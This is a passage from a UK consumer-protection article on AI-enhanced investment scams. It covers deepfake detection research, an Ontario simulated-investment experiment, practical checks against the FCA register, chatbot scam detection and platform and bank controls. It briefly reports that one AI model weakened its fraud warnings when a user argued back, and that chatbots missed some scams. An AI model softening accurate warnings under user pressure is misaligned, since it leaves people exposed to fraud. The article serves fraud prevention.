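Sheree Howard's statement that AI makes scams "harder for people to identify" is therefore well supported if it means that people find it harder to recognise AI-made voices and videos. The portrait study is an exception, but it used still images from mid-2025. However, her statement is about scams, and none of these tests asked people to recognise one. A viewer may believe that a video of Martin Lewis is real and still reject the investment because he never advertises any. Since honest companies also use AI presenters, another viewer may notice that a presenter is AI-generated and invest anyway.

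The growing distrust of genuine recordings is a separate problem. Earlier research mostly found the opposite tendency. Kim and Kim cite a 2022 study by Groh and colleagues in which people leaned towards calling videos real. If listeners have since become more suspicious, some of that suspicion may protect them from scams. But when a bank's fraud team rings about a payment to a false trading platform, a customer who thinks the voice is fake may hang up and let the payment go through. Ringing the bank back on a known number avoids both trusting a fake call and dismissing a real one.

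After surveying more than 8,000 UK adults in August 2025, Which? warned that defensive behaviour could affect how online markets work if it persists. Honest firms that advertise online, not just scammers, would presumably lose some customers.

### Confidence and practice

In the portrait study, people who rated themselves as better at detecting AI tended to score higher. The correlation was moderate on phones (0.41, where 1 is a perfect match) and weaker on computers (0.27). Participants rated themselves after judging the faces but before seeing their scores, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy the test had felt.

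Listeners' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged the scam calls correctly. When the AI voice read the urgent bank-fraud script, 59% of listeners answered "human", and the most common confidence rating was "very confident". *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) also cites research on deepfake faces that found only a weak link between confidence and correct answers.

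The under-35s in the FCA's survey may be partly right about themselves, because younger people recognised more AI portraits, especially on phones. But Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age among listeners between 18 and 49, so being young doesn't seem to help people recognise AI voices.

Practice with immediate feedback helps a little. Players of the listening game got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71.0%. After about 20 rounds they stopped improving. The gain may be an overestimate, because less successful players may have given up sooner. By round 50 only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing.

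General awareness courses may help less than more specific training. Nine of the 22 people who judged the scam calls had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme. They averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. Specific training can work, at least on older fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media* cites a 2025 study in which three kinds of training all improved people's recognition of faces made by StyleGAN, an earlier image generator.

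### What the error rates mean in practice

How reliable a listener's judgement is depends on how common fakes are. If someone hears 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and is as accurate as the players in the 2026 game, they will catch about 36 fakes and miss 14. They will also call 341 of the 950 genuine clips fake, so only about 9% of the clips they call fake will be fake. At the 2021 accuracy rates, the figure would be about 12%.

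Adverts in which a famous person recommends an investment are different, because a large share of them are probably fake. The second column below uses an illustrative figure of 900 fakes among the 1,000 clips.

| | 50 fakes in 1,000 | 900 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 36 | 641 |
| Fakes missed | 14 | 259 |
| Genuine clips accepted | 609 | 64 |
| Genuine clips rejected | 341 | 36 |
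| "Fake" verdicts that are right | 9% | 95% |
| "Genuine" verdicts that are right | 98% | 20% |

When most clips are fake, listeners can trust their judgement that a clip is fake, but four out of five clips they judged genuine would also be fakes. An advert that looks and sounds right therefore deserves little trust, even from someone who is better than average at spotting fakes.

The calculation assumes that people are equally accurate however many fakes they come across. Players in the game knew that many of the clips were fake and were listening for signs. Someone scrolling through social media isn't checking for fakes, so they would probably miss more of them and reject fewer genuine clips than the table suggests.

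### The Ontario experiment with simulated money

Surveys of scam victims can't show how much AI adds to the damage, because they don't separate people deceived by AI from other victims. Public First's *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money* (2026), a report commissioned by the banking app Revolut, estimates that 13.5 million adults have lost money to a scam advert. In a Which? survey, 14% of adults said they had experienced a scam in the past year, which would be about 7.5 million people. The FCA's 2024 survey of 17,950 adults found that only 1.5% had experienced an investment or pension scam in a year, equivalent to around 800,000 people nationally. The surveys asked about different kinds of scam over different periods, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

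The OSC, Ontario's investment regulator, tried to measure the difference directly in an experiment it published in September 2024. It gave 2,010 Canadian adults a simulated $10,000 and showed them six investment posts in an imitation social media feed. Three posts promoted genuine investments (a fund, an automated investment service and a cryptocurrency), and three were scams. Participants had to invest all the money, and part of their payment depended on how their choices performed.

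The OSC randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw conventional scams, modelled on real posts, and the other three saw versions enhanced with cheap or free AI tools. One of those three groups first read a short warning about investment scams, and another saw labels from an imitation browser plug-in that flagged suspicious posts.

| Group | People | Average amount put into scams |
|---|---|---|
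| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams, warning beforehand | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams, browser labels | 489 | $3,682 |

People put 22% more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Given the size and spread of the groups, the true difference in this experiment was probably between 15% and 30%.

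Participants were not very good at avoiding either kind of scam. Dividing the money equally among the six posts would have put $5,000 into scams. The group that saw conventional scams did slightly better than this, and the group that saw AI-enhanced scams did slightly worse.

The simulation then ran for 12 months. The published results match a rule in which the scams lost everything and the genuine investments gained 15%. On average, participants who saw conventional scams finished with $6,485, and those who saw AI-enhanced ones finished with $5,373. AI enhancement therefore cost participants an average of $1,112 in simulated money.

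### What the 22% measures

The OSC used AI to correct the grammar in the fund post and make it more persuasive. For the second scam, it wrote a new offer about an AI trading algorithm. It turned the cryptocurrency post into an AI-generated video with a testimonial from a "respected industry expert".

Only the first change is a straightforward test of better writing. In the second, people may have liked the idea of an AI that trades for them, which a scammer can promise without using any AI. In the third, video may have attracted more money than text whether a person or an AI made it. The OSC reports only a combined total for the three scams, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

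The conventional posts also contained deliberate mistakes in grammar and formatting, which a good copywriter could have fixed without AI. The experiment therefore compares crude scams with polished ones. A fairer test of AI would compare the same offer, in the same format, written by a professional and by a language model.

It is also unclear whether people invested more because the scams were harder to recognise or because they were more attractive, though the OSC's tables contain a clue. Among participants who answered all three financial knowledge questions correctly, AI enhancement raised the average amount put into scams by 37%, from $3,930 to $5,379. The rise was 9% among those who got one right and 13% among those who got none right. It was 30% among people who already held investments and about 13% among those who didn't.

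Knowledgeable people avoided the conventional scams better than others did, but they lost most of that advantage when AI improved the posts. That would make sense if AI removed the signs they relied on. If it simply made the posts more attractive, there is less reason to expect the best-informed people to respond most. This is weak evidence that AI makes scams harder to identify. The OSC warns that its subgroups are too small for detailed analysis, and comparing enough subgroups will produce some differences by chance.

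The 22% figure isn't a reliable guide to real losses, because real investors can refuse every offer, while these participants had to choose something. They typically finished in five and a half minutes and couldn't look up a firm or ask a relative. The OSC argues that AI-enhanced scams could do much more damage in real life, where more is at stake. That is possible, particularly as the experiment didn't test deepfakes or cloned voices, and AI tools have improved greatly since 2024. But people may also be more careful with their own savings than with simulated dollars.

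### How well warnings worked

The advance warning was an ordinary social media post from a trusted source, such as a regulator, with an example of a scam and a list of common signs. According to the OSC, it reduced the amount people invested in the AI-enhanced scams by 10%, undoing a little over half of the damage from AI. But it made people only 4% less likely to put money into at least one scam, so it mostly led them to risk less rather than avoid the scams altogether.

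Participants also read the guidance just before they saw the scams, when it was likely to help most. The OSC cites a 2021 American study in which short videos reduced people's willingness to invest in frauds by 44%. That effect faded over six months, although a reminder strengthened it again. In another study, interactive training helped people to recognise scam emails, but the benefit had disappeared ten days later. A warning may therefore do little for someone who read it several months earlier.

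Browser labels worked much better. They reduced investment in the scams by 31% and made people 18% less likely to invest in any of them. People shown labelled AI-enhanced scams invested less in them than people shown unlabelled conventional scams did in those. The labels appear when people are deciding whether to invest, so nobody has to remember anything.

However, the imitation plug-in flagged all three scams, and a real one would miss some. The scams it missed might look safer than they would without a plug-in. The OSC cites research on false news in which people found unlabelled headlines more believable when other headlines carried warnings.

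By design, the plug-in also flagged one of the genuine investments. The published averages imply that this investment received about $1,057 per person, while the two genuine investments without labels received about $2,631 each. The scams received about $1,227 each. Participants therefore treated the wrongly flagged investment much like a scam, although some of them may have disliked it anyway. They also responded almost identically to red (high-risk) and yellow (medium-risk) labels, so an honest firm with a mistaken yellow label could lose a lot of business.

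There is some evidence that warnings can work with real money too. Between 2013 and 2017, the government of Western Australia monitored money transfers to find likely scam victims, then wrote to them to explain why it thought someone was deceiving them. According to the OSC, 73% of recipients stopped sending money to the places concerned, and another 13% sent less. Some would have stopped anyway because they had run out of savings or become suspicious, so the letters caused only part of the reduction.

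## Checking an offer step by step

The most useful checks on an investment offer rely on facts that scammers don't control, such as the telephone number the FCA holds for a firm or a web address's registration date. AI can improve everything scammers send to a target, but it can't change those records, so the target can do these checks without deciding whether a video, voice or document is genuine.

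One clear failure is enough reason not to pay. Passing one check means much less, because each misses some scams that another would catch.

### Step 1: Stop contact with the seller

It is safer to hang up or stop replying before looking anything up. Otherwise the seller can explain away each result as it appears, and if the target has installed remote-access software, the scammer may be watching the search on screen. The FCA's *Protect yourself from scams* (2017) advises hanging up on anyone who presses for a quick decision, because a genuine business won't mind waiting.

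Many people don't see such pressure as a warning. Only 36% of those who owned or were considering investments told the FCA that a "last chance to buy" offer would make them more cautious, according to Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026).

Stopping contact defeats scams that depend on a deadline, such as those offering a bonus for paying today, but a patient scammer may ring again next week. Until the checks are complete, the target shouldn't install anything or send identity documents, because nobody can take back a copy of a passport once a scammer has it.

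### Step 2: Search Firm Checker for the firm and the service

Investors should open Firm Checker through the FCA's own website, never through a link from the seller. They can then search for the firm by name and select the product or service it is offering. A green or red bar shows the firm's status, according to Spencer West's *FCA launches Firm Checker* (2025). The result also gives the firm's trading name, address, telephone number, website and firm reference number, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA launches "Firm Checker"* (2025).

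Selecting the service matters because an authorised firm may not have permission for what it is selling. It might, for example, have permission to arrange insurance but not to advise on investments. A search for the firm's name alone would show that it is authorised, but a customer who bought an investment from it could lose access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme.

The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) explains that a firm that is only registered can't provide services that need authorisation, and that its customers are unlikely to have either protection. Some sellers are appointed representatives, which work under another firm's authorisation. That firm is called the "principal". If a representative goes beyond what its principal allows, the customer may have no protection, so the FCA suggests asking the principal what it allows.

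This step doesn't catch clone firms, because a search for the copied name finds the genuine firm. Firm Checker also leaves out some of what is on the FCA's full Financial Services Register, including restrictions on crypto activities, past fines, permission to handle clients' money, and information about individuals. Firms that have lost their authorisation don't appear on Firm Checker, while the full register marks them "No longer authorised" or "Revoked".

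If the offer involves crypto or the firm doesn't appear on Firm Checker, it makes sense to search the full register too. The FCA says a crypto firm that isn't on the register is unlikely to have permission to offer crypto products in the UK.

A green result on Firm Checker doesn't guarantee that the money is protected. Authorised firms can also sell products that the FCA doesn't regulate, and Firm Checker can't confirm whether the compensation scheme would cover a particular purchase. A customer can ask the scheme directly.

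If a firm isn't on Firm Checker, a scammer may say that it is based abroad or that its application is still going through. Real exceptions are rare, and anyone who hears such an excuse can ask the FCA's helpline about it on 0800 111 6768.

The FCA estimates that people have used Firm Checker more than 1.9 million times, but this figure doesn't show how many of them were looking up a scam or decided not to pay.

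### Step 3: Ring the firm on the number the FCA lists

An investor can compare the seller's telephone number, email address and web address with the FCA's entry for the firm, then ring the number in the entry. The call is worth making even if everything matches, because scammers can make a genuine number appear on the target's phone. The investor can ask whether the firm employs the person who rang them, sells this investment and owns the bank account for the payment.

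Calling the number in the firm's FCA entry is the step that catches clone firms. Scammers may try to prevent the call by saying that the FCA's details are out of date. This is unlikely but possible, because firms supply their own contact details and most have to update or confirm them only once a year. If the entry has no number, or the number doesn't work, it is safer to ring the FCA's helpline than the number the seller gave.

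A successful call shows that the seller works for the firm, but not that the investment is good or that the firm will treat its customers well.

### Step 4: Look for an FCA warning

Firm Checker shows the FCA's warnings about unauthorised firms, but the separate Warning List is worth searching too, because scammers use several names and spellings. One entry on the list reads "Halal-Earnners / Halal-Ernners", and others consist only of a web address. It helps to search for the web address as well as the name, and to try part of the name. If the firm claims to be based abroad, it also helps to check warnings from overseas regulators.

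If the firm is on the list, that is reason enough to reject the offer, but its absence is only weak evidence that the offer is genuine. The list had 18,582 entries in summer 2026, but unauthorised firms often change their names, as the FCA (2016) points out.

Warnings can also come late. In one case examined by the Complaints Commissioner (2022), who reviews complaints about the FCA, someone reported a website on 28 May 2020, and the FCA issued its warning nearly seven months later, on 22 December. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's regulator took 47 days to publish a warning after someone alerted it to a possible scam, and that a retired man lost $1 million during the delay.

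The FCA may remove a warning after publishing it. In a case before the Complaints Commissioner (2023), an investor checked the FCA's website in July 2017, found no warning about a firm, assumed it was legitimate and invested £5,000. The investor said the FCA had published a warning about the firm but removed it a couple of months before the check.

### Step 5: Check the web address and any app

One step is to compare the seller's web address with the one on Firm Checker, letter by letter and including the ending. An FCA notice about a clone called FTrade lists a web address that ends in ".broker", an ending that looks natural for a trading company.

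Free lookup services show a web address's registration date. A firm that claims ten years of happy customers but registered its address four months ago is probably lying. A new address is weaker evidence against a firm that admits to being new. An old address proves little, because scammers can buy or take over one with a long history.

If the website advertises an app, you can search for it in your phone's official app store. If it isn't there, that is a strong sign of a scam. Finding it is only weak evidence in the firm's favour, since fake apps sometimes get into the stores. Scammers may also bypass the store by sending a link that installs the app directly. The FCA warns against downloading software from a source you don't trust.

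### Step 6: Speak to the bank or someone uninvolved before paying

Anyone considering an offer can ring their bank on the number printed on their card and explain truthfully how the investment came up. Bank staff hear about many scams and may recognise the story even when the firm's name is new. A friend or relative can also help, because they haven't spent weeks getting to like the adviser making the offer. Someone investing a large sum could pay an independent financial adviser from an authorised firm, and MoneyHelper offers free, government-backed guidance.

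Some scammers posing as advisers tell the target in advance that the bank will object to the payment, so they seem to be right when it does. But any careful bank would object to a payment to an unauthorised trading platform, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the adviser is honest.

Banks and friends also make mistakes. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, asked 1,201 American adults to act as a knowledgeable adviser. About one in seven of those who saw a fraudulent investment recommended it, although most participants had scored well on financial knowledge. A friend who has already put money into the scheme also has a stake in it, however sincerely they believe in it.

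### The KnightPips case

A case that Lipson investigated for Which? in August 2026 shows where these checks would have worked. "Kate" (not her real name) is the retired woman from Yorkshire who saw a fake clip of Nigel Farage on *Question Time*. In the clip, Farage accused Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, of not telling the public that they could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off to cheers, and Farage gave out a telephone number.

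Kate rang the number because she thought she needed to act quickly. A man who said he was in Amsterdam asked whether she had ever invested, and she said she hadn't. Soon afterwards, someone calling themselves Daniel Neveraski, supposedly in Munich, rang her on behalf of a trading website called KnightPips. If she had hung up and searched for KnightPips before paying anything, she would have found that it had no FCA authorisation.

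Instead, she paid £200 by credit card to trade currencies. The next day Neveraski told her the Iran war was driving oil prices up sharply and encouraged her to invest in oil. She also sent her driving licence, proof of address and a video selfie for what looked like ordinary identity checks.

Kate found out that KnightPips wasn't registered with the FCA and asked why. Neveraski said it couldn't be registered because it traded in US dollars, but he kept assuring her that it was regulated. The dollar explanation was false. Many authorised firms trade in dollars, and whether a firm needs permission depends on the services it provides in the UK. Knowing about the register didn't protect Kate, because she relied on the seller to explain the missing entry. A call to the FCA's helpline would have exposed his excuse.

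The Warning List would probably not have helped Kate, because the FCA published its warning about KnightPips only after she had paid, while Lipson was investigating. The website gave better evidence. It had been registered only a few months earlier, in December 2025, and it claimed to have Apple and Android apps that Lipson couldn't find in any of three app stores.

Reviews might have helped too. When Lipson looked, 80% of KnightPips' Trustpilot reviews gave it one star, even though the firm had routinely flagged negative reviews and got many removed. Kate might not have seen such poor ratings at the time, because KnightPips' site was so new.

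Neveraski had warned Kate that if she contacted her bank, it would probably say she shouldn't be investing. She then tried to send payments totalling £17,000, but he told her he hadn't received the money. By then she had doubts, so she rang the bank, which stopped the payments. She was lucky, because most UK bank transfers arrive within seconds. Speaking to the bank before sending anything would have been much safer.

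She hasn't got the £200 back, and one later caller said it had all gone on a "poor investment".

Lipson also heard from someone who had seen a similar Farage video on YouTube and ended up dealing with a clone of a genuine UK firm. Searching for the firm's name wouldn't have exposed that scam, but calling the number listed on Firm Checker would have.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people would now describe an offer like this to a chatbot before ringing a bank. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. In the survey, 56% said they trusted AI tools, 29% said they trusted social media influencers, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision only on what AI told them.

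The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, though a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. In October, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reported that the regulator was calling on AI providers to do more to protect consumers.

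Even so, chatbots are fairly good at recognising a scam from a description. Powdthavee gave seven AI models the same 12 investments as the human advisers, and none of the models recommended a fraud. The table shows how often people and AI recommended each kind of investment in their first answer.

| Investment | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulated funds | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but legitimate | 41.1% | 0.5% |
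| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |

The models recommended the ordinary funds less than half the time, so a chatbot's failure to recommend an investment is weak evidence of a scam. A strong warning is better evidence, because the models gave almost no warnings about the ordinary funds, while the frauds received an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant an unambiguous fraud warning.

Powdthavee also tested what happened when the supposed investor argued back, for example by claiming to have done research. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, weakened its warnings by an average of 2.3 points. Claude and Gemini slightly strengthened theirs, although Gemini's warnings about frauds that looked credible had been weaker to begin with. Models switched to recommending a fraud in only nine of 3,350 replies.

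These frauds were easier to detect than many real ones because they promised impossible or implausible returns, or used structures that regulators already identify as fraudulent. A clone firm can offer an ordinary bond at a believable rate, and a chatbot given only those terms has little basis for flagging it. The models tested are also older than the ones most people now use, which probably perform better.

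In *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, a study for the security company F-Secure, Squire tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 35 scam scenarios written as everyday requests for help. She wrote each scenario in four versions with progressively more warning signs, and gave every version to both chatbots three times. They flagged about 95% of the fully described scams without being asked directly about fraud.

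However, ChatGPT gave full warnings in only two of three identical runs about a job reshipping parcels, a common way of recruiting people to move criminals' money or goods. In the other run, it gave no warning. Neither chatbot ever objected when the user asked for the quickest way to scratch 20 gift cards and read the codes to a man on the telephone. About one in five harmless questions also produced a scam warning.

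*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reported much lower scores of 64% for an older ChatGPT model and 65% for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. The different models and tasks could explain much of the gap, but it shows that 95% isn't a general accuracy rate for chatbots.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for Firm Checker because a firm's permission is a specific fact that can change at any time. Raconteur reports that Claude wrongly told testers that the crypto exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, which in 2021 had ordered the exchange to stop regulated activities in the UK. In 2026 Which? asked five AI tools 15 personal finance questions and scored their accuracy between 58% and 67%. ChatGPT directed the Which? testers to a pensions advice body that no longer exists, and several tools gave American information unless the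 question mentioned the UK. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative.

A chatbot is most useful for raising doubts. Squire recommends giving it the whole story, without passwords or account details, and asking directly, "Could this be a scam?" If Kate had mentioned the television clip, the excuse about dollars and the remark about her bank, a current chatbot would very probably have warned her. The other checks are still necessary if the chatbot gives no warning. A chatbot on the seller's own website doesn't count as a check, because the seller controls its instructions.

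### What to do after paying

A victim should contact their bank first, because it may still be able to stop a payment, as Kate's did. They should also tell the bank about any remote-access software so that it can protect the account. The bank can explain whether the reimbursement rules apply. Someone who paid by card should ask the card provider whether it can reverse the payment. Victims should make no further payments to the platform.

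The next step is to report the scam to Report Fraud on 0300 123 2040 or through its website. People in Scotland should report it to Police Scotland on 101. The FCA also wants to hear about investment scams, including from people who spotted one before losing money, because a report may lead to a warning for others.

People checking an offer should save the advert, messages, web addresses and payment details early. KnightPips' website went offline shortly after Lipson contacted the company, and a victim without screenshots would have lost that evidence. Anyone who installed software at the adviser's request should disconnect the device from the internet, have the software removed, and change their passwords on a different device.

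Victims who sent identity documents should also watch their bank statements for unfamiliar activity. Lipson notes that Kate still has to look out for identity fraud, although she lost only £200. Anyone who later offers to recover the money needs the same checks as the original seller.

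## What platforms, banks and authorities can detect

No organisation sees an investment scam from beginning to end. The platform that carries the advert doesn't hear the phone calls, and the bank that sends the money usually hasn't seen the advert.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform or search engine | The advert, the advertiser's account, complaints from users | The calls, the false balance, the loss |
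| Victim's bank | The amount, the receiving account, the customer's usual payments | The advert and what the "adviser" told the customer to say |
| FCA and police | Reports from many victims, suspicious websites | Scams that nobody has reported or found |

### Checking who placed the advert

In the UK it is a criminal offence to promote financial products unless an FCA-authorised firm has issued or approved the promotion, or a narrow exemption applies. A platform can therefore reject most investment scam adverts by checking the advertiser, without judging the video. Google, Bing, Meta, X and TikTok have voluntary policies of accepting paid financial adverts only from authorised firms, according to *Ensuring account integrity*, part of a 2026 consultation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

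These checks can work very well. The FCA says financial scam adverts on Google initially fell by almost 100% after the company introduced its policy in 2021. Taiwan's government reported a 96% drop in investment scam adverts after a 2024 law made platforms check financial advertisers. But Ofcom warns that Taiwan gave no definitions or baseline, so the drop may partly reflect changes in detection or reporting.

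Meta made the same commitment in 2022. The FCA tested whether Meta was keeping it for a week in November 2025 and found 1,052 adverts from advertisers without the necessary authorisation, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026). The FCA had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of them to Meta. Meta could have blocked those roughly 590 adverts by acting on names it already had, without needing to recognise a deepfake.

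The review covered only currency trading and contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. Nobody outside Meta knows how many such adverts ran that week, so the review doesn't show what share Meta missed. Some of the advertisers may have been real businesses promoting themselves illegally. Meta said it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. That is too slow to protect many targets, because scammers often ring people within a day of them registering.

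Reuters also tried to place a Facebook advert promising returns of 10% a week, without ticking the box to declare it as a financial advert. Meta approved it in Britain. In Australia, where platforms that fail to detect scams risk fines of up to A$50 million, Meta blocked the same promotion and asked for proof of authorisation. One advert in each country is a very small test, but it suggests that Meta could recognise an undeclared financial advert and wasn't applying the same check in Britain. Meta attributed the difference to improvements in its Australian process.

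A platform also has to make sure advertisers are who they claim to be. Ofcom suggests comparing an advertiser's details with the FCA's register, then sending a code to an email address at the web domain on the firm's entry. A clone firm that has copied a reference number should fail this check because it can't read the real firm's email. Ringing a firm on the number listed in Firm Checker works on the same principle.

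The check can still fail if criminals take over the advertising account of a genuine firm that has already passed it. Ofcom's draft rules would therefore also require better account security, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code as UK loses 200m a year*.

Some platforms can't easily check the advertiser. According to Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026), they sell advertising space through automated auctions run by other companies and may not know who the winning bidder is or what the advert contains. They can still choose which companies they deal with and list the kinds of advert they won't accept.

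### Face matching, AI labels and users' reports

Meta extended a face-matching system to the UK in March 2025 for public figures who opt in. When Meta's other systems flag an advert as a possible scam, the software compares any public figure's face in it with the photographs on that person's Facebook and Instagram profiles. If the face matches and Meta decides that the advert is a scam, it blocks the advert.

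Face matching identifies the person rather than testing whether the picture is fake, so it can catch adverts that pair a genuine photograph with an invented quotation as well as deepfakes. It can't catch adverts that use an invented "trading expert" or a celebrity who hasn't opted in. It may also miss adverts where the celebrity appears only on the linked page. Some scammers show the platform's reviewers a harmless version of that page, a practice known as cloaking.

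Labels for AI-made content depend mostly on the uploader declaring that AI was involved, or on information the AI tool stored in the file. Scammers have no reason to declare it, and the stored information can disappear when someone edits or copies the file, so a missing label is no evidence that a video is real. Legitimate adverts can also carry an AI label. The browser labels that worked well in the Ontario experiment flagged suspicious offers, whether or not AI had made them.

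Users' reports catch some of what automated systems miss, but they often come late or not at all. In a survey that Ofcom describes, only 43% of people who realised that a paid advert had led them into a scam reported it to anyone. About a fifth of people who had engaged with a fraudulent advert took between a few days and more than a month to realise it was fraudulent. Among those who didn't report a suspicious advert, 45% thought reporting it would make no difference.

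People also won't report an advert they think is genuine. Ofcom showed people a fake advert featuring a public figure who has repeatedly said they don't do adverts. Even so, 23% thought it was genuine and 18% weren't sure.

### What automated deepfake detectors miss

Companies also sell software that estimates whether AI made a picture, voice or video. Developers train it on large collections of real and fake examples to recognise the small traces that particular AI systems leave, such as unusual patterns in the pixels or sound. A new system leaves different traces, so a detector that scored well on older fakes may miss its output. Social media platforms make detection harder still when they compress files, which removes fine detail and adds new marks.

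Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test built from fakes that circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors that had scored well on older research collections did far worse on it. Commercial detectors did better, but still not as well as human forensic analysts. Retraining on recent fakes helps until the next generation of AI systems appears, so a detector's accuracy figure means little without the date and type of the fakes in the test.

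Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor way to find scams, because honest advertisers use AI too. Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 1,000 investment adverts, of which 200 are scams, and that AI helped to make 120 of the scams and 240 of the 800 lawful adverts. The detector would flag 360 adverts, only a third of them scams, and would miss the 80 scams made without AI.

Some scammers use AI tools that platforms provide for making adverts. Ofcom proposes that platforms test how criminals could misuse these tools and fix the weaknesses they find. This could make scams a little harder to produce, though it wouldn't affect scammers who use other tools. Ofcom also quotes a safety technology firm's estimate that the cost of voice cloning fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars within a year.

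Deepfake detection is more useful combined with other evidence than on its own. A probable deepfake of a famous person, a new advertising account and a link to an unauthorised trading site would together justify blocking an advert, even if the platform couldn't be certain the video was fake.

### Meta's income from scam adverts

Platforms earn money from scam adverts until they remove them. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. That figure is global and includes adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it isn't an estimate of Meta's income from investment scams.

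According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. If the estimates were accurate, about 90 out of 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising. With a lower threshold, Meta would stop more scams but also ban more honest businesses, and it would lose revenue with every ban.

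Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. It also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half over 18 months. A fall in reports could mean that there were fewer scams, that users found the fakes more convincing, or that they had stopped reporting them.

The campaign group Reset Tech searched Meta's platforms for adverts that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut during two weeks in summer 2025. It found 2,913 and classed 51.1% of them as likely scams because they had at least three warning signs, such as impossible returns or a false endorsement. Meta told Reuters that these criteria were subjective and that the group hadn't confirmed that any of the adverts were scams. It also said the suspected scams had reached far fewer people than the legitimate adverts, which it took as proof that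 its controls were working.

Meta also said that verified advertisers provided 70% of its advertising revenue in 2025, up from 55% at the end of 2024. Verification should make advertisers easier to trace, but this share doesn't show how many scam adverts remain, because a campaign costing a few thousand pounds can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

### The Online Safety Act's duties in December 2026

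The Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to deal with fraud in users' posts and profiles since March 2025. Its separate duties on fraudulent paid adverts are not yet in force as of early December 2026, so Ofcom can't fine a platform under the Act for running a paid deepfake advert.

A legal challenge to the rules on which services the duties would cover caused part of the delay. After it ended in August 2025, Ofcom moved the consultation to about July 2026 in its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025). Ofcom published its draft code on 10 July and took comments until 2 October. The government backed the proposals on 1 December, and Ofcom expects to publish its decisions by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

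The duties will take effect some time after publication. Ofcom's *Legal framework* (2026) explains that the code must go to the government and then to Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later along with the advertising duties. If Ofcom finished in June 2027, the duties would be very unlikely to begin before September, and Parliament's summer break might delay them further.

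The duties will apply to 15 services named in Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*. Eleven are large platforms where users share content: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. The other four are Google Search, Bing, the search function in ChatGPT and a search function within Facebook. Yahoo, where the victim who lost more than £162,000 first saw the fake BBC article, isn't on the list.

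These services will have to use proportionate systems to prevent people from seeing fraudulent paid adverts, limit how long such adverts stay up, and remove them quickly once the services know about them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Meta, that could roughly equal the yearly income from scams and banned goods projected in its own documents.

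The Act's definition of a fraudulent advert includes an unlawful financial promotion. A platform will therefore be able to act against an advert because nobody authorised has issued or approved it, without having to prove that a video is fake or that an investment doesn't exist.

The draft contains nearly 40 measures, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*, and Ofcom says no major platform has all of them in place. Platforms could comply by taking other measures instead. Ofcom also wants them to scan every advert automatically for financial content before anyone sees it, because scammers won't declare that content themselves and the authorisation check would miss their adverts. It planned a separate consultation on scanning for autumn 2026.

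Even after the duties begin, they won't cover what happens once the target leaves the advert. WhatsApp is on the list, but an "adviser" who messages a target there isn't placing a paid advert. The Act also prevents Ofcom's codes from recommending technology that analyses private messages.

### What banks check before sending the money

A bank's automated systems compare each payment with the customer's normal behaviour and with what the bank knows about the receiving account. A first payment to a new account, a sudden transfer from savings or signs of remote-access software can raise the payment's risk score. The receiving bank may notice other signs, such as an account that collects money from many strangers and quickly sends it on.

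These checks don't depend on how realistic the video was, so better deepfakes don't directly weaken them. But a bank may see little sign of fraud when the victim sends money to their own account at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange. The account name matches, and the money reaches the scammer only in the next transfer, which the bank can't see.

When someone sets up a new payee, most UK banks also check whether the name matches the account. A mismatch is a useful warning, but the "adviser" may explain it away, for example by saying the account belongs to a payment partner. A match shows only who holds the account, not that the investment exists.

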